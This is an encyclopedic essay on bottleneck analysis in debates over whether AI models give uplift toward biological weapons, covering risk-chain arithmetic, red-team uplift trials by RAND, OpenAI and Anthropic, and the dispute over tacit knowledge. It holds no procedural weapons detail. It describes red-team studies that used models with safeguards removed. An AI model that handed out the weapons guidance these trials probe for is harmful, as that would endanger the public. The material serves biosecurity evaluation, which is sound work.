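# Bottleneck analysis of bioweapons development in debates over AI uplift

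## Stages and bottlenecks before the AI debate, 2018 to 2020

Bottleneck analysis is a method for judging how much a new technology changes the chance that someone could make and use a biological weapon. An analyst divides the work into a few broad parts, estimates how hard each part is for a given kind of person or group, and looks for the part where most attempts would fail. Specialists in biosecurity, which tries to prevent the deliberate misuse of biology, applied this method to synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) some years before they applied it to artificial intelligence. Since 2023 it has been the main way of arguing about whether AI models make biological weapons easier to obtain.

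Bottleneck analysis assesses how much easier a whole weapons effort becomes when a technology makes one part of it easier. The overall gain may be zero. For example, a group that can plan twice as fast but still cannot produce anything is no closer to a weapon. If the technology eases the part that had stopped the group, the gain could be very large.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it. The baseline is usually access to the internet alone. A stage is one broad part of a weapons effort, such as planning, acquisition, production or delivery. The bottleneck, or limiting step, is the stage or missing capability that most limits the chance of completing the effort. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on as text, figures or instructions, which is also how language models receive and produce it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain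 by practice or from working with others and can hardly put into words.

Governments have a practical reason to care where the bottleneck lies, since a hard stage is also a place to add safeguards. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lays out the steps to biological harm so that policymakers can choose where to intervene. The US Department of Homeland Security had already used a stepwise model in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk, which treated each attack as a sequence of events with a computed probability. Reviewers at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on scientific questions, pointed out that the resulting rankings depended on the assumptions behind each of the model's many steps, a criticism that also applies to most later models.

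### The National Academies' framework

By the mid-2010s, American officials and scholars disagreed about how much synthetic biology mattered. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, listed genome editing under weapons of mass destruction in his 2016 testimony to Congress. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) had called it one of the field's "myths" that a growing community of amateur biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment. Other sceptics thought older methods would serve an attacker just as well.

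The Department of Defense, working with other agencies, asked the National Academies for a framework of criteria that different analysts could apply in the same way at different times. The National Academies responded in June 2018 with *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). The report's unit of analysis was the capability, meaning something harmful that an actor might be able to do with the help of synthetic biology, whichever tools the actor used. In *NASEM Report*, a commentary on the public briefing that accompanied the release, Denton thought this focus was perhaps the most influential thing about the work, because so much earlier biosecurity writing had concentrated on technologies or on risky lines of research.

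The committee considered four factors for each capability. *Usability of the technology* covers how mature and accessible the methods are, and *usability as a weapon* covers whether the product would work as a weapon. *Requirements of actors* covers the skills, resources and organisation an attacker would probably need, and *potential for mitigation* covers what defenders could do before or after an attack. The committee rated these factors qualitatively, relying heavily on expert judgement, and then ranked twelve capabilities by relative concern.

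The factors could point in opposite directions for the same capability. The committee placed two of the three capabilities in the top group because the technology was already usable. It placed the third there chiefly because its novelty would make it hard to counter, although the committee thought it would require a high level of expertise. The committee ranked gene drives in humans, which are genetic changes that spread through a population by inheritance, at the bottom because it thought they would take generations to have an effect and so were impractical as a weapon. The ranking shows which capabilities worried the committee more than others, but it does not assign probabilities to them.

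The committee then listed the bottlenecks and barriers that held back nearly every capability, along with the scientific or technical developments that could remove each one. It also marked the developments that commercial demand would probably drive. Agencies could use the list to decide which research to monitor, even though nobody could predict when a given barrier would be overcome.

The list is organised by capability and does not follow a single attack from intention to release, so readers cannot multiply probabilities along it or use it to identify one stage at which attempts in general fail. One capability may face two separate obstacles, and another may face a different one. The committee also distinguished knowledge barriers, where nobody yet understands the biology well enough, from technological barriers, where scientists understand the principle but lack adequate tools. Neither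 category quite describes a novice who lacks what any specialist knows, and much of the later argument about chatbots has centred on that gap between novice and specialist.

The National Academies' committee called its analysis "a snapshot in time" and expected some bottlenecks to widen as the field advanced. It had no access to intelligence on who might want to attack or what they could do, so it declined to use the terms "threat assessment" and "risk". Without information on actors, it wrote, "a likelihood of harm cannot be fully estimated".

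The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025) examined AI tools trained on biological data and found that they provided uplift mostly in ideation and design. It judged that physical production remained a bottleneck, though automated laboratories might later ease it. The report kept the four factors of 2018 and recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies respond to the appearance of a particular dataset or capability by looking for the next one it would make possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a 2026 briefing for the US Congress, likewise notes that someone must still physically make and evaluate an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical use.

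### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

The 2018 framework left out the actors. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) added them in *Who Should We Fear More*, which considers biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. They used a risk chain, a model in which an actor must pass every stage in turn, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Matthew Walsh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, reproduced their chain in the first version of *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024). The chain has six broad steps: the intention to do harm, an idea of the means, the biological data, the physical pathogen, its testing and its release.

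For an actor of power x facing N independent steps, the chance of completing the chain is

P(x) = p₁(x) × p₂(x) × … × p_N(x)

Power here stands for everything that makes an actor more capable, such as skill, money, equipment and organisation. Sandberg and Nelson assumed that the chance at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply through a middle range and levels off close to one. A common curve of this shape is the logistic,

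pᵢ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − dᵢ)))

where dᵢ is the power at which an actor has an even chance of passing step i, so that a larger dᵢ means a harder step, and k sets how steep the climb is.

They also assume that the number of actors falls with power according to a power law, n(x) ∝ x^(−α), so each doubling of power divides the number of actors by the same factor. With α = 2, for instance, there are a quarter as many actors at twice the power. The likely source of an attack then depends on n(x) × P(x), the number of actors of a given power times each one's chance of success, which rises with power.

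When the steps differ in difficulty, an actor with a fair chance at the hardest step will pass the others almost every time. The overall chance of success, which is the product of the chances at each step, is therefore close to the chance at the hardest step alone. This is the mathematical basis of bottleneck analysis, and it is why so many later writers have looked for one decisive stage.

The other main result is that the number of steps affects who is likely to be behind an attack. In the model, an attack would probably come from a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but removing steps quickly makes weak actors the more probable source. In an invented example, a strong actor passes each step with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. Over six steps, a strong actor is 3⁶, or 729, times as likely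 to succeed as a weak one, so an attack is about seven times as likely to come from the strong side. Over three steps, with everyone's chance of passing each remaining step unchanged, that advantage shrinks to 27, and the weak actors together are nearly four times as likely to be the source.

### When several stages become easier

The two results suggest different attitudes to a technology that makes several stages easier but leaves one unchanged. A comparison of two imaginary chains shows that the right attitude depends on how unequal the stages are.

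Chain A has four stages that an actor passes with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.05. The chance of completing it is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3.3%. Chain B has five stages at 0.5 each, so the chance of completing it is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. If a new tool makes the four easy stages of chain A certain, the chance of completing that chain rises from 3.3% to 5%, a factor of 1.5. If the tool raises four of the stages in chain B from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance rises from 3.1% to about 33%, a factor of 10.5.

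The overall success rate cannot exceed the rate for the stage that the tool does not improve. However much the other stages improve, that limit is 5% in chain A and 50% in chain B. The claim that AI does not affect the bottleneck is therefore reassuring only if one stage is far harder than the rest. Chain B has no bottleneck in any strong sense, because every stage is an obstacle. The chains' overall rates, 3.3% and 3.1%, are too close to tell them apart, so the rarity of successful biological attacks cannot settle which chain is the better picture.

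*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023), a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, firmly supports chain A. Montague argues that, for weapons with very large consequences, one step is vastly harder than all the others, and that only highly resourced actors who set out to do harm could pass it. If so, easier access to biotechnology matters much less than one would expect from the number of newly equipped amateurs. Montague relies on general reasoning about biology and technological development, citing an absence of empirical data, and the conclusion does not extend to smaller attacks.

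Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that EU law should oblige providers of AI models like ESM3, which predicts and designs proteins, to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. They compared ESM3's functions with a chain of seven steps in bioweapons development and judged that it could make four of them easier. Peppin and colleagues had written in 2025 that biological AI tools were unlikely to add much to real-world risk. In response, Qureshi and colleagues cite Sandberg and Nelson's mathematics to argue that a tool need not transform the whole chain to increase risk, because easing several steps effectively shortens it.

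The argument is arithmetically sound for chain B, but it shows almost nothing about chain A unless the hard step is among the four. Sandberg and Nelson's result about length also concerns steps that disappear, and making a step somewhat easier comes close to that only when its probability of success approaches one. Qureshi and colleagues call their step-by-step ratings subjective and sort them into "likely", "realistic possibility" and "unlikely", without estimating how much easier any step becomes. Their argument therefore shows that easing several stages can matter, but not whether it does here.

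### Are the stages independent?

Multiplying probabilities along the chain also requires independence, meaning that for an actor of a given power, passing one stage must not change the chance of passing the next. Sandberg and Nelson's formula meets this requirement because it uses the same x in every factor. The calculation becomes unreliable when an analyst instead multiplies average success rates taken from a mixed group of people.

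If the skilled half of a group passes each of five stages with probability 0.9 and the unskilled half with probability 0.1, the average at every stage is 0.5, and multiplying the five averages gives the 3.1% of chain B. But the skilled half completes the chain 59% of the time and the unskilled half almost never, so the true average for the group is close to 30%. Multiplying the averages therefore gives a result that is too low by a factor of more than nine, and it doesn't show that nearly all of the danger comes from the skilled half.

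In the model, a narrow AI tool may raise the chance of success at only one stage. A general assistant that helps with planning, learning and organisation looks more like an increase in x, which raises every factor at once. The S-shaped curve implies that such an increase would help actors near the threshold most, and would do little for those far below it or already well above it. Lalitha Sundaram, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes a similar argument without the mathematics. She says that the usefulness of AI depends on the stage, on the actor and on what that actor can already do and absorb.

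The formula also gives each actor only one try at each stage, but a person who fails in private can often try again. If the hard stage of chain A allows ten independent attempts at 0.05 each, the chance of passing it at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 3.3% to about 26%. Assuming ten independent attempts is surely too generous as a general rule. Attempts take money and time, and each one may attract attention. They are also rarely independent, because someone who fails for lack of a skill will tend to fail again for the same reason. Still, a low success rate on first attempts is weak evidence that a stage will stop a patient actor, particularly one who learns from each failure.

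The number of stages is partly arbitrary. Walsh's first version has six, the final version has five, and the ESM3 paper has seven. Splitting one stage into two doesn't change the overall probability if the two new probabilities multiply to the old one, but people who estimate each stage intuitively are unlikely to ensure this. Twenty stages that each look easy, with a 90% chance of success, give an overall chance of only 12%. A count of how many stages AI makes easier therefore means little by itself.

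### Walsh's adaptation to AI

In the final version of the paper, from June 2024, Walsh rebuilt the chain for AI around five steps: ideation, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. The method compares paired scenarios, one with AI and one without, to see whether the probability or the consequences differ. Both scenarios keep the same steps because Walsh judged that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary.

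To illustrate the calculation, Walsh used data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 participants wrote answers to five tasks that roughly matched the five steps. Half could use a chatbot and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Experts had scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as stand-ins for probabilities, drew one at random for each step, multiplied the five together and repeated this 10,000 times. The average overall probability was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. With the consequence arbitrarily set at 100,000 deaths in both cases, the expected number of deaths was 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

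Most of the threefold difference comes from multiplying across the five steps. Raising the typical score at every step from about 3.5 to about 4.4 out of ten is enough to raise the product from 0.005 to 0.017. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference in its own study, and neither had the research organisation RAND in a similar one. Multiplying small, uncertain gains can produce a large one, but the result is no more certain than the gains themselves. Walsh's procedure also draws the score for each step separately, which assumes that a participant who did well on one task was no more likely to do well on the next. Walsh acknowledges before starting the calculation that scoring well on a written answer is very different from completing the step.

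Walsh therefore also offers a qualitative method, which is to return to the Academies' 2018 ranking, identify which AI tools bear on each capability, and rate the four factors again. This would show where AI changes the ranking, but not the size of the absolute risk. Walsh includes a table of rough ratings for an unskilled actor, labelled as the author's judgements alone. The ratings are not always easy to follow. Acquisition, for example, receives a low chance of success although most of its requirements are also low. Ideation is the only step with a high chance of success, and Walsh concludes that AI's effects on acquisition, production and weaponisation may be more important to understand than its effects on ideation.

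## Tests of attack planning, 2023 to 2026

The scores that Walsh multiplied came from a planning study, an experiment in which experts mark written plans or answers and nobody does laboratory work. Researchers turned to such studies because the early evidence was mostly anecdotes about alarming chatbot answers, and nobody could tell whether those answers gave an attacker anything that a web search would not. RAND's preliminary report of 2023 found that language models could generate concerning text, but left the effect on a real operation to future research.

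Measuring uplift requires comparing people who use an AI model with people who have only the internet. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to test whether their most advanced models could help anyone produce biological or nuclear weapons.

### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reported an experiment in which researchers played attackers in teams of three. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, a person with experience in biology and a person who knew language models well. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an operational plan for one of four scenarios.

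Twelve of the fifteen teams entered the main comparison, four without a model and eight with one. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model that RAND calls A, and one had a different model, B. The three teams left out of the comparison had other mixes of skills, and all worked on the same scenario with a model.

Four specialists in biology and four in security rated the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged biological feasibility. The security specialists judged operational feasibility, meaning whether the attackers could carry out the plan with the resources in their scenario. The specialists scored the plans separately, spent two days discussing their disagreements and then gave final scores. RAND combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a viability score V, their geometric mean:

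V = √(B × O)

A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3, but a plan that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of only 2.2. As in a risk chain, a strong part cannot fully make up for a weak one. Mouton and colleagues reported these averages for the twelve teams:

| Group | Teams | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
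| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points below the internet-only group. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with model A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only group (p = 0.87), and teams with model B scored 0.56 points below it (p = 0.25). The largest gain was 0.88 points in operational feasibility, for teams with model A, which was not statistically significant either (p = 0.14).

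No plan reached the satisfactory range, which begins at 7. The best of the twelve scored 5.11 and the worst 1.98.

The experiment was very small. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. The number needed is probably closer to twenty times as many, because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size. Their published figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the models may have helped a little or hurt somewhat more, but a large benefit is unlikely, at least for those models and teams.

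Team members' backgrounds seem to have mattered more than access to a model. Two of the three extra teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest of the fifteen scores. The third knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest. Mouton and colleagues credit its careful reading of the academic literature, not the model. The score is also probably too high, because only four specialists marked the plan and they did so without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would put it below the best of the twelve main teams.

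### What the null result can show

Mouton and colleagues found no output that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet-only group, and concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023. The models may have added nothing to a web search. But in the chat logs, model A refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the internet, so for those teams the experiment was partly a test of safeguards. Model B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. One team said it had got the information it needed from model B, then produced the lowest-scoring plan of the twelve.

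A model that lacks useful knowledge is harmless even if its safeguards fail, but one that has the knowledge and refuses to share it is safe only as long as it keeps refusing. RAND could not tell which explanation was right because it did not test any model without safeguards. The test may also have been too small to detect a real but modest effect, which is compatible with either explanation.

Mouton and colleagues also note that their participants may have represented real attackers poorly, and that the teams differed in knowledge, deadlines and commitment. They add that the study did not measure how far the task exceeded the models' abilities, so it could not show whether the next generation of models would be able to do it.

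The study tested only the planning stage. Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out a plan, including the laboratory work, to be harder than writing one, but they didn't observe any of that work. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could help with production or delivery. Planning was itself a serious obstacle for people with these skills and this much time, since every team failed to write a satisfactory plan, with or without a model.

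### OpenAI's five tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the study from which Walsh took the scores, appeared in the same month as RAND's but divided the process differently, into ideation, acquisition, magnification (making more of the material), formulation and release. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants worked individually on five tasks covering these stages, in one session of up to five hours.

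On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no time savings. It cautioned that completeness might have risen partly because language models write long answers, while people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find.

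The experts appear to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time struggling with its safeguards. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards.

The lack of statistical significance depended on how OpenAI did the analysis. Because some results will look significant by chance when many comparisons are made, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Five measures on five tasks in two cohorts, for example, would make 50 comparisons and a threshold of 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison. The correction reduces false alarms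 but makes real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI points out that missing one could be the worse mistake in a study meant to give early warning.

RAND's method tested whether a team could produce a coherent overall plan. Its two scores separated biological from operational weaknesses but could not show whether a plan failed at acquisition or at production. OpenAI tested the stages separately, and participants did not have to combine them into one plan. Each task used a different biological agent and process to avoid teaching anyone a complete method. One participant's five scores therefore do not describe a single attempt, which is another reason to distrust the overall probabilities that Walsh calculated from them.

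The studies also suggest different obstacles. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Because bioterrorism is rare despite this, it thought laboratory access and expertise in relevant disciplines were more likely to be the bottleneck. RAND's teams could also use the internet, but they still wrote poor plans. Finding information and judging how to use it seem to be separate problems, and a study that scores answers to well-defined questions mostly tests the ability to find it.

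### Walsh's critique

In March 2024, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND and OpenAI may both have overstated their results. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although it had tested only the writing of plans. OpenAI had described a mild uplift in "threat creation", although it had tested only access to information.

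Walsh also objected to reducing long texts to single numbers. Two of RAND's plans could earn the same low score for different reasons, and those reasons might show governments where to intervene. OpenAI gave no credit for later steps if a participant had missed an early one, so someone who made one early mistake could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. That rule reflects the fact that later steps depend on earlier ones, but the resulting scores don't show which step people find hard.

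Walsh also objected that RAND had chosen not to name the models it tested, so nobody could compare the results with those for other systems. Walsh's objection that OpenAI had tested only one scenario was less convincing, because OpenAI had used different agents and processes for its five tasks. Finally, it is hard to decide who should run such studies, because companies have an interest in the outcome and independent researchers often cannot get access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards.

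### Anthropic's planning trial of 2025

Companies did run most of the later trials. In July 2025 Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed such a trial for only one of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. (The comparison evidently left out older work such as OpenAI's.)

Anthropic reported a trial of attack planning in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document describing its tests of the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%.

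Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4. This is a ratio of scores and does not mean that someone with the model would be 2.53 times as likely to obtain a weapon. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the higher level of risk. That caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have given a ratio of about 2.9. However, the trial could not have shown a fivefold uplift, because with the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only four.

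Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They include automatic filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related help, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them. The planning trial was one of several reasons for the safeguards. Outside experts who put questions to the model had also seen substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition process, and its scores on automated virology tasks had improved.

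In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the trial as an update to RAND's null result and pointed to the progress of models since 2023. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards that hindered RAND's teams, and it used different tasks, time limits and marking schemes. Anthropic's results for its own models are better evidence of progress because they share the same updated marking scheme. The uplift was 1.53 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

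### Trained biologists and newer models in 2026

Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no expertise in weapons. In one, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than the six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview still had two of these mistakes.

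Treating the 18 points as a risk chain shows how much such a gain might matter. Participants averaged 6.6 mistakes with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, so they passed about 63% and 76% of the points. If all the points were equally hard and independent, the chance of passing all of them would be about 0.03% (0.63¹⁸) with Opus 4.6 and 0.7% (0.76¹⁸) with Mythos Preview. That is more than a twentyfold increase, but failure remains almost certain. Anthropic had set its level of concern at an average of fewer than 1.8 mistakes, and 1.8 mistakes would give a 15% chance on the same assumptions. These percentages are only illustrations, because real mistakes are not independent and people can correct them. They also concern a written protocol, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be difficult for experts to carry out.

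In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to develop a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. The graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed, and considered the results similar to those for earlier models. All ten biologists had the model, so the trial could not measure uplift compared with using the internet alone.

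Anthropic nevertheless kept strict safeguards on Mythos Preview. It uses a lower threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that could help capable teams make new ones. It could not be confident that Mythos Preview was below the lower threshold. It treated the later Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic said the judgement about the higher threshold was much less clear than before, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

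In one exercise reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from 2026, experts working with the model produced scenarios that they rated as largely feasible, while Anthropic's science and engineering fellows, given similar instructions, produced plans that were only marginally feasible. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Expertise still seems to matter a lot, but in a defensive planning exercise from the same document, graders could not reliably distinguish the work of specialist teams from that of general biologists when both had the model and an experienced user of language models to help. Neither exercise had a group with only internet access, so the ratings cannot show how much the model contributed.

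### Why developers respond to gains in planning

These trials do not establish that planning is the bottleneck, but developers are not sure that it isn't, so they have reason to take even a modest gain seriously. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic said that it did not know how much hands-on skill mattered compared with theoretical knowledge, and that some experts thought the tacit knowledge barrier was overstated. If that barrier is low, better planning could considerably raise the chance of completing the whole chain of steps. A planning trial may also detect a more general ability, since a model that can find the errors in a plan might help the same person when something goes wrong in practice.

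Anthropic's policy requires stronger protection when the company cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, so an inconclusive trial is enough to trigger this requirement. Anthropic also said that acting early gave it time to develop and refine the safeguards before it clearly needed them.

OpenAI reached a similar position. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some of its coming models to reach its high-risk classification for biology. OpenAI later put ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks, in that category. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the decision a significant step. OpenAI said it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards.

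The case for precaution is strongest when the possible harm is very large and the safeguards impose little burden, though filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, examined whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision on Opus 4. The tests support the decision as a precaution because they left open a serious possibility that Opus 4 would enable a novice to make a weapon, but they do not show that it would. Better planning trials could not determine this either, because it depends on what people can do in a laboratory. Researchers began to test that directly in studies such as the 153-person trial published in 2026.

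## The dispute over tacit knowledge, 2025 to 2026

During 2025, the argument about AI and biological weapons shifted from information to skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review published that December, found that public language models gave no meaningful uplift in planning and conducting an attack, and noted that access to information was only one part of the risk chain. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, described growing evidence that models were lowering some barriers for both novices and experts. If models can supply the explicit knowledge, know-how may be the remaining bottleneck.

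### Kinds of tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, wrote in 1945 that buyers and sellers act on a local understanding that they often cannot fully put into words. Polanyi, whose work is the usual reference in the natural sciences, argued in 1966 that scientists rely on traditions, learned practices and unstated standards as well as explicit methods.

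*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026), by scientists at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could write down, or already has, but that is usually hard to find. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as muscle memory. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team, whose members each hold only part of it.

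A language model can plausibly learn a good deal of the expert judgment, because some of it appears in writing and specialists can supply more. It can also describe a bodily skill, but the user still has to practise it. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology with plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under guidance. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that laboratory robots guided by AI could eventually make such expertise easier to transfer. A group has to build communal knowledge by working together.

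### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, argued for the importance of tacit knowledge in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), which drew on interviews with former American and Soviet-era weapons scientists. In her account, developing bioweapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however much a government spends. Her 2026 article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies the argument to AI. She writes that since the 1980s, commentators have expected each new biological technology to remove the need for expertise.

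Her objection starts with written protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. A protocol contains only what its authors could put into words, and it suits the laboratory where they wrote it. Anyone who uses it elsewhere has to adapt it to different equipment, supplies and people.

Her main example is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a second facility had to produce. That facility had extensive documents and samples, but it needed five years to succeed. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

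This is strong evidence that documents are not enough, because the staff had the backing of a state weapons programme. The implications for AI are less clear. Like a chatbot and unlike a document, the visitors could answer questions, but they had also designed the weapon and could watch their colleagues work. Even with their help, adaptation took years, so an adviser as good as the original designers would have removed only part of the delay.

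Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a novice could use such an adviser well, because someone who does not know the field cannot tell whether a model's advice is correct. She points to experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge its model caught more mistakes, which supports her argument. This objection should weaken as models make fewer errors. Her other objection would apply even to a model that made none, since correct advice is still explicit knowledge, and the user still needs the skill to carry it out and adjust it.

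She gives at least as much weight to integration, the work of making the stages fit together over time. Each stage requires different expertise, and a product that is satisfactory at one stage may fail at the next. Both the American and the Soviet programmes sometimes failed to solve such problems.

A risk chain can easily leave out integration, the handover of work from one stage to the next. Suppose a group has a 0.8 chance of passing each of five stages if it starts that stage with everything in order. If every handover works, its chance of completing the chain is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each of the four handovers works only 70% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. Multiplying the results of experiments that test each stage separately would give the 33% figure.

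A larger team has more skills, but they are harder to integrate, and secrecy makes this harder still. In a 2012 article also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that covert programmes suffer more than open ones because hiding the work restricts the flow of knowledge. She therefore favours responding first with policies that disrupt programmes, such as export controls and on-site inspections, rather than by regulating a new technology. She also wants researchers to observe what scientists can do with AI tools in practice before anyone regulates the tools.

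### The case against relying on tacit knowledge

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this kind of reasoning has created a false sense of security. They think AI companies' safety assessments underestimate the danger because the companies assume that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop an attacker, and use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that poorly represent what a real project requires.

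Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate. They break the supposed barrier into separate capabilities, which they call elements of success, and ask whether a model could give guidance on each in words. To show that formal training is not essential, they describe a lone attacker with no scientific education who completed a demanding chemical project with the help of online sources. They also question three AI models from 2024 and conclude that the models could already guide a motivated user.

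The lone attacker is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can learn such work without an apprenticeship, but one success is no evidence of how many others tried and failed. Brent and McKelvey consider the chemistry more complex than the relevant laboratory biology, but complexity may be the wrong basis for comparison because, as Olvera points out, contamination in biological work can multiply, which makes small mistakes harder to contain. The attacker also had no AI model, so the case is evidence of how high the barrier is, but not much evidence about uplift. The conversations with models can show that guidance is accurate, but not that a novice could follow it or would have done worse with a search engine.

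The disagreement is partly about definitions. If knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words, any know-how that a model can explain no longer counts as part of the barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to reducing tacit knowledge to tips that people can readily verbalise, because some of what experts do is unconscious and some belongs to no single person. Brent and McKelvey's approach is still useful because it requires anyone who relies on the barrier to say which skill an attacker would lack, but it cannot show that the remaining skills are unimportant.

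Jia and colleagues ask how long each skill takes to learn, whatever its type. They complain that "tacit knowledge" covers everything from simple manual techniques to the judgment of a veteran scientist, which makes a series of separate obstacles look like one very high wall. They give these estimates:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
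| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years |
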